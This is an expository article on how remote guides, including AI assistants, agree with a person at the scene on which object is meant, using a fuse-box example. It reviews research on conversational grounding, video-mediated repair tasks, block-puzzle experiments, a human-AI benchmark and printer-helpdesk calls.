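# Establishing which object is meant when an AI guides a person through a physical task remotely

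## What it takes to agree on which object is meant

Remote guidance is help with a physical task from someone who is not at the scene. Telephone helpdesks and emergency call handlers have long provided it, and AI systems that converse by voice now do too. The helper knows the procedure, but the person at the scene handles the objects, so each instruction has to name an object clearly enough for that person to find the right one.

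Suppose a person wants to replace a kitchen light fitting and must cut the power first. They stand at a fuse box with twelve switches while an AI talks them through the job. Two of the switches are labelled "kitchen". One feeds the ceiling light and has a small 6 printed on it, its current limit in amperes; the other feeds the sockets and has a 32. The AI tells the person to turn off the kitchen switch. They turn one off, say "okay" and go to get the ladder.

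"The kitchen switch" is a referring expression, a set of words that picks out a particular object. The referent is the object the AI means, in this case the switch for the ceiling light. The AI is the guide and the person at the box is the worker, though many studies call them director and matcher, or expert and novice. The socket switch is a distractor, an object the worker could mistake for the referent. If the worker turns it off instead, the wires in the ceiling stay live. This is a wrong-object error, in which the worker performs the intended action on an unintended object.

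### Reference as joint work

Early accounts treated reference as the speaker's job alone. *Changing Ideas about Reference*, by Clark and Bangerter, describes David Olson's 1970 version, in which the speaker surveys the possible objects and chooses a description just sufficient to single one out. By that standard, the guide in the fuse box example gave a bad description because the label fits two switches, but a guide who cannot see the box has no way to know that there are two.

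*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposes that the speaker and their partner establish a reference together. The speaker gives a description, and the partner accepts it either openly ("okay", "right", a nod) or by letting the conversation move on. A partner who can't accept the description may have misheard it, may think it doesn't suit the object, or may find that it fits more than one and ask "which one?" Either person can then correct the description, add detail, or replace it. The new version also needs to be accepted, and they repeat the process until both take the reference as understood, before starting the next step. At the fuse box, the worker might answer that there are two kitchen switches, and the guide might add "the one with the 6 on it". They then both accept the full description, which combines the label and the number.

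Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs added detail to this account with an experiment on eight pairs of students. An opaque screen separated the partners, who had identical sets of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram figure, an abstract silhouette made of seven geometric pieces, with no ordinary name. One partner, the director, had cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the second set in the same order. Both could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in a new order each round.

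Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says okay, accounted for 18 percent of placements in the first round and 84 percent in the last. In the first round, matchers asked for more description on 36 percent of placements and offered a detail of their own for the director to confirm on 37 percent. The error rate was only 2 percent.

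Having fewer cards left to tell apart seems to explain only part of why the descriptions got shorter. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position in the first round, but only 0.4 fewer in the sixth, although the pool of remaining cards shrank just as fast. By then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted. An older experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, which Clark and Bangerter recount, shows that practice alone does not shorten descriptions either. Speakers whose partners responded cut their descriptions from ten words to two, while speakers who talked into a tape recorder did not shorten theirs at all.

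Identifying a figure in the tangram game was easier than identifying a switch in a fuse box. Both partners knew that their cards were identical, whereas a guide on the telephone has to find out what the box contains. The figures also had distinctive shapes, and 90 percent of the later references relied solely on lasting features such as shape and appearance. Twelve near-identical switches have few such features beyond a label and a number. The word counts are therefore of little use for estimating how long a guide will need at a fuse box. There is better evidence that the cycle of presenting and accepting applies outside the game, because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also drew examples of it from everyday conversation and from a task in which people assembled a water pump.

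A partner's acceptance shows that they believe they have understood, but they may be wrong, which matters a great deal for guidance. Directors could not always tell whether "okay" meant "I follow you so far" or "I have found the figure and placed it". In the first round, they followed up after an acceptance on 35 percent of placements, sometimes for this reason. Clark and Bangerter therefore separate the goal of identification, where the partner picks out the object, from the goal of grounding, where both parties establish the shared belief that the partner has picked it out. The worker who turned off the socket switch and said "okay" had identified the wrong object, though both parties believed it was the right one.

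### What the parties can take as shared

Any description draws on common ground, which is what both parties know and know that they share. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, use an invented story to show why both parties must know that the knowledge is shared. Ann and Bob read in the early newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later sees the correction and his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has. Both now know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But if she asks him about the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he is still likely to think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she has seen only the early edition.

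Clark and Marshall can add further layers to the story (what Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows, and so on), and each layer allows a new misunderstanding. Nobody can check an endless list in the second or two it takes to say "the movie", so they propose that people look for a single piece of evidence that is enough to establish all the layers at once. For example, if two people sit at a table with a candle between them and each sees the other looking at it, they don't need to check anything more.

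The candle is an example of what Clark and Marshall call physical copresence, where the parties perceive the object together. They name two other basic sources of common ground. Something can be shared because one party has mentioned it and the other has understood, or because both belong to a community in which everybody knows it. The sources can also combine. If Ann mentions a candle to Bob, its wick becomes common ground too, because people in general know that candles have wicks. The weaker the evidence, the more the speaker has to assume. When Ann and Bob see the candle together, she only has to assume that he is attending to it at the same moment and reasons normally. If she tells him about a candle, she must also assume that he has understood her words. If she relies on a shared community, she must assume that he belongs to it and that its members know the thing she means.

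An AI that guides by voice alone doesn't share the worker's view of the fuse box. It can draw on what it and the worker have already said, and on guesses about the worker's background. "The 6-amp breaker" would be enough for an electrician. A tenant who has never opened the box may need "the kitchen switch with a small 6 on it", and may first need to be told that the switches have numbers.

Looking at the same thing together gives people common ground about an object only if each of them can recognise it. *Dissecting Common Ground* tests Clark and Marshall's model against a real reference repair in the operating room of a teaching hospital, in a case that involved learning to recognise the relevant structures in endoscopic surgery. A trainee can look at an image that contains the referent and still be unable to tell which part the surgeon means.

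*Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that many studies credit common ground with effects that a simpler theory could explain. A speaker may reuse a description because it comes easily to mind, without considering what the partner knows. To show an effect of common ground, an experiment must hold the information constant and vary only whether the parties share it. The tangram study did not do this. The tape-recorder comparison comes closer, since its speakers had the same chance to remember their earlier words and still did not shorten them. But it varied the partner's responses, not whether the information was shared. This objection matters less for the design of a guide, because a description that relies on something the worker does not know will fail however the speaker came to choose it.

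### How sure is sure enough

People never establish understanding perfectly. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, hold that they aim for the mutual belief that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This grounding criterion is higher when more is at stake. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give the example of a man who tells someone where he lives. A listener who plans to visit him sets a higher criterion than one making small talk at a party. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concede that their findings do not bear directly on this part of the theory, because the study never varied the criterion and the players presumably all set it high.

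The wish to save work can conflict with the criterion. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this wish the principle of least collaborative effort: the parties try to minimise the work that both of them do together, from the start of a reference to its acceptance. Speakers often offer a description they suspect is inadequate and let the partner help to correct it, rather than perfecting it first to spare the listener. They do this because time is short, because the full description would be too complex to take in at once, or because they do not know what the partner will accept. A guide who cannot see the scene usually lacks that knowledge, so it may be sensible to say "the kitchen switch" and wait for an objection, provided that the worker does object when the description is inadequate.

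Workers often won't say that a description is unclear. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who rejects a description risks offending the speaker and looking incompetent, and prolongs an exchange that both would rather keep short. These pressures encourage people to tolerate gaps in their understanding, and even to feign understanding. The guide and the worker may also disagree about how much understanding is enough. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps checking that his five-year-old understands an instruction long after the child thinks it necessary. Like the father, an AI guiding a worker at a fuse box has to hold to the stricter standard that a live wire requires, even when the worker is satisfied with less.

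Clark and Brennan describe four techniques people use to agree on which object is meant when its identity matters. The partner can offer an alternative description ("the one next to the bathroom switch, you mean?"), or can point at the object or touch it. The speaker can name the object on its own and wait for a response before going on, or can say the name with a rising intonation to invite a yes or no.

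### What the medium changes

Which of these techniques is worth using depends on how the parties communicate. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have, and classify the telephone and video conferencing as follows.

| Property | Meaning | Telephone | Live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both parties are in the same physical surroundings | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | No | Yes |
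| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes |
| Cotemporality | Each receives a message at about the time the other produces it | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over earlier messages | No | No |
| Revisability | The sender can revise a message before the other gets it | No | No |

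Video adds one property, visibility, which means that the parties can see each other. This is not quite what the fuse box task requires because, as Clark and Brennan note, people can see each other without seeing what the other is doing or looking at. A worker who points the camera at the switches gives the guide a view of the work, and perhaps of the worker's hand, but not of the face. If the worker can see the same picture, the two have a shared view, which provides part of what copresence would. The measured effect of a shared view depends on what the camera shows.

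An AI guide can also differ from what the table shows. A voice system that does not listen while it speaks lacks simultaneity even on an ordinary telephone line, so the worker cannot interrupt to say "there are two of them". However, software can compose and check a sentence before speaking it, which gives it some revisability but adds a pause.

Each missing property makes some technique harder to use. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort involved, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the listener has to receive and understand it. Both have to deal with starting up, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, displaying things, making faults and repairing them. People often accept more of one kind of effort to reduce another. Clark and Brennan discuss a study by Philip Cohen in which tutors instructed students in assembling a pump, either by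 telephone or by keyboard. On the telephone, tutors tended to have the student identify a part and confirm it before they gave the instruction. At the keyboard, they put the part and the action in a single message. Clark and Brennan's explanation is that taking a turn requires much less effort in speech than in typing. They proposed this after Cohen had his results, so it is plausible but was not tested as a prediction. It does suggest that a guide using voice can separate "find the kitchen switch with the 6 on it" from "now turn it off" with little extra effort. Separating them is useful because a worker who has not yet heard the action cannot perform it on the wrong switch.

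### Grounding between people and grounding in images

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observed that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use "grounding" for any linking of text to data or to a non-textual medium, while cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two parties establish the mutual information they need. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguished five senses of the word and complained that writers often conflate them.

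Linking words to part of an image is usually called visual grounding. Older work limited the task to phrases that describe exactly one thing in the image. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) widens the definition to include questions and instructions. AI researchers also use grounding in Clark's sense. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025) applies it to vision-language models, which take in both images and text, using dialogue games derived from the tangram task.

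Visual grounding doesn't require the worker to understand which object is meant. At a fuse box, a guide may mark the correct switch in its camera picture while the worker's finger rests on the other one. But poor visual grounding can also prevent the conversation that would have corrected the mistake, because a guide that overlooks the second switch has no reason to ask about it. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of oversight with Japanese instructions to a robot, such as a request for "the mug" in a scene with more than one. A small open version of Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, recognised the ambiguity in 32.8 percent of cases where several objects of the same kind fitted the words, compared with 96.7 percent where the ambiguity lay in a pronoun such as "it".

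## Deciding what the guide should see

A guide may have only the worker's words, or it may also get photographs or live video. The video can come from a camera facing the work area, such as a phone on a stand, or from one on the worker's head. At the fuse box, each arrangement gives the guide some of the information it needs, and the guide has to ask the worker for the rest.

| Arrangement | What the guide learns about the switches | What it still has to ask |
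|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | Whatever the worker mentions | How many switches there are, what their labels say and which one the worker has chosen |
| Photographs | Labels, positions and distractors, such as the second kitchen switch | What has changed since the last photograph and where the worker's hand is now |
| Live video of the work area | The worker's hand and the movement of a switch, as well as the layout | What the small print says and what lies outside the picture |
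| Camera on the worker's head | A closer view that turns with the worker | What the worker can see beyond the edge of the picture |

Ordinary video calls mostly show faces. Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003) note in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* that many studies have found no benefit from cameras trained on people's heads. They also describe work by Gaver and colleagues in which people working on a shared object spent most of their time watching the video of the object rather than each other's faces.

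### Bicycle repairs with an expert in another room

Live video of the work costs more than a phone call, and the worker has to keep the camera on the right spot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran two experiments to test whether the video improves repairs.

Kraut, Miller and Siegel, in *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (1996), had 60 students replace the saddle on a ten-speed bicycle, adjust its front brakes and install its front derailleur, which moves the chain between the front rings. All had an online manual. Fifteen worked alone, and the other 45 could also talk to a bicycle repair expert in another room. Each student wore a hard hat with a small camera above the left eye and a tiny screen in front of the right. Some pairs had speech and video, some had speech without video, and some had video with an audio link that carried only one voice at a time.

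With an expert's help, students took an average of 7.5 minutes per repair, compared with 16.5 minutes when working alone. They earned 79 percent of the available points for quality, compared with 51 percent, and 93 percent finished all three repairs, compared with 62 percent. But adding video to the speech link made no measurable difference to speed, quality or the number of repairs completed.

Video did change how the pairs talked. Workers described what they were holding, doing or seeing an average of 55 times per session without video and 40 times with it. During one step, attaching a cable to the brakes, experts who could see the work offered help without being asked about twice as often as those who could not (7.4 times against 3.8). In one session, the expert saw the worker move from the brakes to the handlebar and start to undo the cable there. He then told the worker about a quick-release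 lever that would loosen it.

A pair without video had to discover a mistake through words. The expert asked the worker to find a loose cable running between the two brake arms. She said she could see a tiny one with a little horseshoe-shaped piece hanging from it. The expert realised she was looking at the cable that came down from above instead, and told her so. He then moved a cursor over the correct cable in the manual's diagram, and she found it.

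Kraut and colleagues (1996) state that every pair saw the same manual page and that both partners could move the cursor on it. In a later account of the same experiment, they state that pairs without video did not share the manual (Kraut and colleagues, 2003). The transcript fits the earlier account. If that account is right, pairs without video could still point at a shared diagram, so the experiment compared video with speech plus a diagram, and video might have shown a larger advantage over speech alone.

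Fussell, Kraut and Siegel (2000), in *Coordination of communication*, reported the other experiment, which added the missing comparison with a helper at the worker's side. Twenty-five workers each made one repair with the helper beside them, one with speech and the head camera, and one with speech only. Three of the twelve helpers were professionals, but pairs with a professional were not reliably faster than pairs with one of the other nine, whose limited experience came from taking part as workers and watching a training tape.

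Workers needed about 9 minutes per repair with the helper beside them and 13 minutes with the helper at a distance, whether or not the helper had video. Pairs averaged 80 utterances per repair side by side, 123 over the speech link, and 138 with video. Fussell and colleagues reported that pairs were more accurate side by side than over the speech link. In the 2003 analysis, which compared all three arrangements, the difference in rated quality fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

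Neither experiment counted wrong-object errors. The quality checklist covered only the finished repair, for example whether the saddle was level, so a worwho picked up the wrong part and then put it down lost only time. At a fuse box, the same mistake could be serious. Although this video link did not speed up repairs, the experiments leave open whether it would have prevented a dangerous mistake.

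### Why the head camera fell short

The recordings from the second experiment show how pairs identified the derailleur in each arrangement. When one pair worked side by side, the worker asked what the derailleur was, and the helper could point and say "this thing". With video, the helper described roughly where it hung, and the worker aimed the camera at a part and asked "That?" When they could only speak, one helper had to describe two bolts and a clamp shaped like a stretched letter C. Once the part was in the picture, video made it easier than speech alone to agree on which part was meant.

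Getting an object into the camera's view took time. The camera showed less than the worker could see, and it did not always point where the worker was looking. Some parts lay on a table or on the far side of the bicycle. Pairs with video spent many turns establishing what the helper could see, with questions such as "Can you see the table?" Such questions almost never came up in the other two arrangements. When one worker said "Look at this", the helper replied "Look at what?" Kraut and colleagues (2003) think this extra effort may have cancelled out the time saved by shorter descriptions.

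The helpers also had no way to point at a part they could see. They had to describe it, which some found frustrating. Marks drawn on the video can take the place of pointing, but this system didn't have them.

The equipment also had faults. Kraut and colleagues (1996) list a poor camera angle, resolution too low for close-up views, and a mismatch between where the camera pointed and where the worker looked. The picture also updated more slowly when the worker moved a lot. When parts were small or out of view, a helper who could see the bicycle might still have to ask whether the worker was loosening or tightening a bolt.

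These explanations came after the results, and the experiments did not test them separately. But later work makes it unlikely that video of a workspace is useless in general. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2004) describes a 2003 study by Fussell, Setlock and Kraut in which pairs performed better with video of the workspace than with speech or text alone. The helpers could also make gestures that the worker saw in the picture, which may explain some of the improvement. In the same study, a fixed camera with a wide view worked better than a head-mounted camera when the task was to build a robot.

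A wide view that shows all twelve switches in the fuse box means the guide can see that two have the same label before it tells the worker which one to turn off. But each label is smaller in a wide view, so the worker may need to bring the camera closer once the guide has identified where to look.

### Two uses of sight

A guide that watches the work can learn the current state of the task, for example that the kitchen lighting switch is now off. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The guide can also learn whether the worker has understood an instruction. After it says "the one with the 6 on it", it can see whether the worker's finger goes to that switch or another. This evidence of understanding is part of grounding. A single picture usually provides both kinds of information, so it is hard to tell which one the guide and worker are relying on.

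Gergle and colleagues built a computer puzzle to study them separately. One person, the helper, saw a finished pattern of four blocks and told the other, the worker, which blocks to pick out of eight and where to put them. Only the worker could move the blocks. Because the work area was on a screen, the researchers could show it to the helper immediately or after a delay, tilt it, or hide part of it, without changing the worker's view.

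In a 2004 experiment, 12 pairs took an average of 52.3 seconds per puzzle when the helper saw the work area without delay and 76.7 seconds when the helper could not see it. When the view was delayed by 3 seconds, they took 69.6 seconds, which was not reliably better than having no view. The view saved the most time when the puzzle's blocks slowly changed colour, so no name for a block stayed accurate for long.

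The workers adapted to what their partners could see. Pairs gave about 3.1 spoken confirmations of understanding per puzzle when the helper had no view and 1.3 when the view was immediate. Workers accounted for most of this difference. Their own screens had not changed, so they must have been making up for what the helper couldn't see. Gergle and colleagues (2004) point out that a view of the action is more reliable than such confirmations.

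In one of three experiments with the puzzle, *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) compared plain blocks with tartan ones, which are hard to name. Without a view, pairs were much slower with the tartan blocks, but with an immediate view the difference almost disappeared. A guide therefore gains most from a camera when the objects are hard to name. For example, a camera would help a guide identify one of twelve unlabelled switches, but a single red valve among grey ones can be described without it.

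The researchers rotated the helper's view, and in some cases flipped it, to disrupt the pairs' descriptions while leaving the helper aware of progress. They altered the target pattern in the same way, so the helper could still compare the two and see whether a block was in the right place, but "left" and "above" no longer meant the same thing to both people. The 32 pairs took 37.1 seconds per puzzle with matching views and 85.9 seconds with rotated ones. Pairs used fewer spatial terms when the views differed, and some helpers instead told the worker to keep going until the block reached the right spot. Remarks about the state of the task, such as "ready for the next one?", did not become more common, which suggests that the helpers could still follow the work.

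The last experiment varied how much of the work area the helper could see, to disrupt the helper's awareness of the task while keeping the blocks easy to describe.

| What the helper could see | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4 seconds |
| An area the size of one block | 67.6 seconds |
| An area the size of four blocks | 59.1 seconds |
| The whole work area | 54.5 seconds |

Even the smallest view saved about 25 seconds. It showed the helper which block the worker had picked up, so the helper could tell whether the worker had understood the description. Larger views added a smaller saving, most of which Gergle and colleagues (2013) attribute to better awareness of the whole puzzle. When the 24 pairs had only the small view, they made more remarks such as "ok, done", but they used spatial terms about as often as before. One helper asked the worker to pan across the puzzle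 to check it.

The separation is not complete, because a larger view also helped more with tartan blocks than with plain ones, so it probably made some descriptions easier as well as showing progress. The rotated view mainly made instructions harder to word. Helpers could still tell whether an instruction had been understood by seeing which block the worker picked up. Seeing the right switch move therefore does not give a guide a good way to describe that switch in advance. For that, it needs to know how the scene looks from where the worker stands.

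Nearly all the puzzles ended in a correct solution, so the researchers measured time instead of errors. Their results show how a view speeds up the discovery of a wrong block when the worker can put it back, but not how often a worker would act on the wrong object when the action is irreversible.

### When seeing more does not help

A bigger or sharper picture helps only if it shows something the guide needs. *Effects of the amount of shared information on communication efficiency* (Karsenty, 1997) compared three kinds of help conversation in which the two people shared different amounts of information. Sharing more did not necessarily produce better help, but communication was much less efficient when specific pieces of information were missing.

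Part of the reason is that people who ask for help from a distance adapt their requests to what the helper can see. They mention things that a person beside them would notice. The workers in the block puzzle did much the same when they confirmed their moves to a helper who had no view. Another reason, suggested by the bicycle repairs, is that a picture can take more effort to get than it saves.

However, people cannot report what they have not noticed. A tenant who has seen only one of two kitchen switches will not mention the other, no matter how carefully they adapt to a guide that cannot see. A view can reveal things the worker would never think to report. Gergle and colleagues (2013) cite a later study, Karsenty (1999), in which a view of the workspace improved information gathering and recovery from ambiguous requests for help.

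For the fuse box, one sharp photograph of all the labels may therefore help the guide more than several minutes of unsteady video. The switches do not move by themselves, and the photograph would show both kitchen switches and their numbers. Video becomes more useful when the worker reaches for a switch, because the guide then needs to know where the hand is. None of these experiments compared photographs with live video on a real fuse box, so this is an inference from what each kind of picture contains.

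### A shared view with an AI partner

All the pairs so far consisted of two people. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapted the block puzzle for a person and an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Forty people each worked with the model by text chat, half as helpers and half as workers. The helper saw the target pattern and had to get the worker to choose four pieces out of 24, many of which looked alike, and put them in the right places. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more, which reused the same pieces in new arrangements.

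In half of the pairs, the helper could see the worker's progress in snapshots rather than live video. The system sent the helper a snapshot each time the worker messaged to say they had made a move. The other pairs had only words.

Pairs with the snapshots more often reproduced the target exactly, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Exact reproduction is a closer measure of wrong-object errors than the completion times in the earlier puzzles, although a piece in the wrong position also counted as a failure. Poelitz and colleagues found no reliable difference in the total number of words, but with 20 pairs in each group they could easily have missed a modest one. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without the snapshots.

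The pairs without snapshots asked for clarification and corrected each other less often than the pairs with snapshots, whereas human pairs in the earlier studies had made up for a missing view by checking more. In one exchange where the model was the helper, the person asked whether their last move was right. The model replied that it could not see their progress and went on to the next piece, instead of asking the person to describe what they had placed. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking for clarification because the model did so little with their questions.

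Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about AI guides. First, the comparison of exact solutions combines pairs in which the model was the helper with pairs in which a person was. In the second group, a person looked at the snapshots and spotted the mistakes, so the overall gain does not show how well the model could use the snapshots. Second, the study used an old model, GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models. Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to GPT-4.1 and expect other models, prompts and interfaces to give different results.

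A newer model may well ask better questions and remember corrections, but it will still be unable to see a mistake that no picture shows. The finding that a shared view helps is therefore likely to hold for longer than the other findings. A designer who cannot provide a view should test whether the guide asks the worker to describe the chosen object, since GPT-4.1 did not do this reliably.

### What a live camera can still miss

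An assistant that accepts live video can have the same problems as the human helpers in the bicycle experiment, even with a far better camera. The most basic is that an object may be outside the frame. If a phone is held close enough to read the number on one kitchen switch, the other may be out of the picture, and the assistant may assume that the visible one is the only kitchen switch. The human helpers sometimes said that they couldn't quite see a part. An assistant also needs to say when it can't see something, and to ask for a wider view before it relies on a description such as "the kitchen switch".

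The worker also has to know what the assistant can see. Kraut and colleagues (2003) recommend that designers give the helper a wide view and make clear to both people which parts of the scene they share. A phone's screen shows the worker what the camera has in frame, but a worker wearing a camera on their head may have no way to check, and may say "this one" about a switch the assistant has never seen.

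Movement and distance can blur a label, so a picture that shows twelve switches may not be sharp enough to tell a 6 from a 16. A guide that guesses the number may confidently pick the wrong switch. A close-up still photograph can make the number legible, or the worker can read it aloud.

The worker's hands can block the camera's view just as the worker picks out a switch. A finger resting on a switch may cover its label, and a hand reaching across the box may hide several switches at once. The assistant can then see that the worker has chosen a switch but not which one. It may be able to identify the switch by its position in an earlier picture of the uncovered labels, provided that the camera has not moved much since.

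Delay is harder for the worker to notice. Gergle and colleagues (2013) summarise their earlier research, in which they varied the lag in the helper's view of the puzzle from 60 to 3,300 milliseconds and found that communication broke down above 950. An assistant's lag includes the time it takes to send the picture, process it and start a spoken answer. If this takes 2 seconds, the worker's finger may have left the switch by the time the assistant says "yes, that one". The 950-millisecond figure comes from people moving blocks on a screen, so it is not a safety limit for other work. Gergle and colleagues (2004) expect delay to matter less when the objects change slowly, but that may not help at a fuse box, where the switches stay still while the worker's hand moves.

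Sampling frames at intervals instead of taking in continuous video adds to the delay. At one frame per second, the latest frame can be almost a second old before the model starts to process it. Turning off a switch takes less time than that, so one frame may show every switch on and the next may show the socket switch off, with no frame of the finger approaching it. The assistant would then detect the change too late to stop the worker.

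The closest experimental evidence comes from the rotated puzzle, where some helpers saw a new picture only when the worker sent one. Pairs took 72.5 seconds per puzzle in this arrangement, compared with 50.5 seconds with a continuous view. Workers did try to compensate, sending about 12 pictures per puzzle when the two views differed, compared with about 5 when they matched. A worker at a fuse box can compensate by holding a finger still beside the switch, leaving the label visible, until the assistant has a clear picture.

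## Finding out what the person has in front of them

When there is no camera, or the camera misses something, the guide has to learn about the scene from what the worker says. Telephone helpdesks for office machines work this way. The operator knows how a model of printer is built, but has to learn the settings and faults of the particular printer from the customer.

Researchers at Xerox Research Centre Europe spent three weeks watching operators at a European call centre help customers with printers and copiers. The operators acted as guides and the customers as workers. For legal reasons, the researchers could record only the operators' voices. The customers' words come from field notes, and some of their turns are missing. The study is therefore better evidence of how operators asked than of how customers answered, and we can't use it to work out how often references failed.

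### A call about smudges

*The Practical Indispensability of Articulation Work to Immediate and Remote Help-giving* (Crabtree, O'Neill and colleagues, 2006) follows one call from start to finish. The customer reported poor prints with "sort of smudges on them". The paper calls an opening like this "specifically vague". From it, the operator learns what sort of trouble to look into, and both sides expect to work out the rest together. The customer had no way of knowing which details would matter for the repair, so they could hardly have given a better description.

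While they talked, the operator searched a database of known faults. She chose the category "image quality", then asked whether the smudges appeared when the machine was printing and also when it was copying. She repeated the answer (both) and chose the narrower category "smears and smudges". She had to fit the customer's everyday description to the database's terms before she could look up a remedy.

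Next the operator asked the customer to copy a page from the glass, to find out whether the smudges appeared when the original went through the document feeder, when it lay on the glass, or both. She also asked for the "image counts" of the xerographic module, which forms the image in toner, and the fuser module, which fixes the toner to the paper with heat. She explained that these counts showed how many thousand copies each part had made, and that a part past its limit might be causing the smudges. After 48 seconds the customer asked where to find the counts. The operator described the way through the machine's menus, and another 70 seconds went by, so a question she had asked in a few seconds took the customer about two minutes.

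She waited until then to direct the customer to a part. She asked whether they knew where the xerographic module was, offered to explain exactly where, and started from the front door of the machine, which the customer could find without knowing any technical names. The remedy didn't work and the centre called out an engineer. We can infer little from this about how good her questions were, because the fault may have needed an engineer anyway.

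### Letting the worker hear the interpretation

The customer in this call never saw the database, so if the operator had chosen the wrong category, the customer could have objected only to what the operator said aloud.

Crabtree and colleagues compare this with a university library, where two users asked the help desk for "market intelligence". The librarian began a title search on a screen that all three could see, and one of the users immediately said that it wasn't a book. The librarian tried other categories, which the users accepted or rejected, and eventually took them to the reference area. She later told a colleague that they had wanted information on breweries. The request was as vague as the customer's smudges, but the users could correct the librarian's wrong guesses as she made them.

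An AI guide's interpretation is as hidden as the operator's database. Suppose the worker at the fuse box reports a row of small switches and one big one. The guide may take the big one for the main switch when it is a safety switch that protects only some of the circuits. If the guide doesn't check this assumption, every later instruction may depend on it. If it asks "Is the big one labelled 'main switch'?", the worker can correct the mistake in a few words.

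### Learning how the worker talks

By asking about the xerographic module, the operator could also better judge how much detail the customer needed. A person who knows where the module is can follow shorter instructions from then on.

Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied this kind of adjustment in *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987). They had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York City landmarks by talking about them. In some pairs, one person knew the city and the other did not; in others, both had similar knowledge. The partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost immediately. Experts then adjusted when they used a landmark's name and when they described what the picture showed. They also taught novices some of the names, which made later references more efficient.

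People showed how well they knew New York by the names they used and the ones they failed to recognise, so nobody had to begin by asking. A guide can listen for the same evidence when helping someone at a fuse box. A worker who mentions "the 6-amp breaker" has shown more knowledge than one who mentions "the little switch with a 6". *Designing Technology as an Embedded Resource for Troubleshooting* (Castellani, Grasso and colleagues, 2008) reports that the call-centre operators also fitted their help to the knowledge that customers showed as they talked.

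An electrician on the telephone may use every term correctly and still not have noticed the second kitchen switch in the box. By contrast, both partners in the landmark task had the pictures in front of them, so an expert who correctly judged how much the novice knew could choose suitable words straight away.

### "Which door? Left of what?"

Castellani and colleagues use these two questions to sum up the confusion that often arose when operators gave directions. *Representations can be good enough* (O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues, 2005) reports a call in which a door caused the trouble.

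The operator wanted the customer to look for jammed paper. She described two doors on the upper left of the machine, one that opened downwards and another in front of it, which covered a hot area that the customer must not touch. The customer put down the phone, went to the machine, and came back after a long wait having found only "the big door and the little side door". The operator described the doors again and added that the customer could open the upper one after sliding away the finisher, a unit attached to the side of the machine. The customer replied that there was no paper and only one door. On her third attempt, the operator explained that there was an upper and a lower door on the left, and that the upper one had two doors that opened. The customer went back to the machine and removed the paper.

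The customer may have been counting the doors visible from outside, while the operator was counting one that came into view only after the first was open. If she had first asked which doors the customer could see on the left side, she would probably have found the difference before the first trip. Instead, the customer had to search for a door near a hot part of the machine using a description that did not match what they saw.

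O'Neill and colleagues trace such breakdowns to three causes. The operators had pictures and menu charts, and could walk over to a machine of the same model in the call centre, but these showed a typical machine, not the customer's. They often mimed an action or pointed at a picture as they spoke, though the customer could not see them. They also knew what the customer was doing only from what they heard. One operator asked a customer to open a cover that was already open, and another called a green plastic guide blue. Customers could correct errors like these because they had the real machine in front of them.

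The operators did not always accept such corrections. In another call, the operator told the customer to find an energy-saving option in a menu. The customer couldn't see it and read out the options that were there. The operator's chart included the option, and a colleague explained that if it was missing, someone must have turned the feature off. The customer objected that the machine did go into standby. The operator repeated the colleague's explanation and moved on, so they never settled whether the feature was off on this machine.

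O'Neill and colleagues point out that operators had good reason to be surer about doors than about menus. Every machine of a given model has the same doors, so when a customer can't find one, it makes sense to describe it again. Menus change with the settings, so an option may be missing. A fuse box is more like a menu than a door, because previous owners may have added circuits, moved them or written new labels over old ones. When the worker's account differs from the manual, the guide should start by believing the worker and look for the reason for the difference, rather than repeat the instruction.

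### When the telephone is in another room

Having to walk to the copier made all this slower. Castellani and colleagues found that the phone was rarely near the copier, because phones tended to be in private offices and copiers in shared spaces. Customers were reluctant to call support on their own mobiles. Some walked back and forth between the two, some had a colleague relay the instructions, and some refused to troubleshoot.

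Operators gave instructions one step at a time to customers who were at the machine, and several steps at once to those who had to walk to it. The customer looking for the two doors had to remember where they were, how the first one opened, what to look for and what not to touch. If the first part of the instructions doesn't match the machine, the rest is useless, and the operator won't know until the customer returns.

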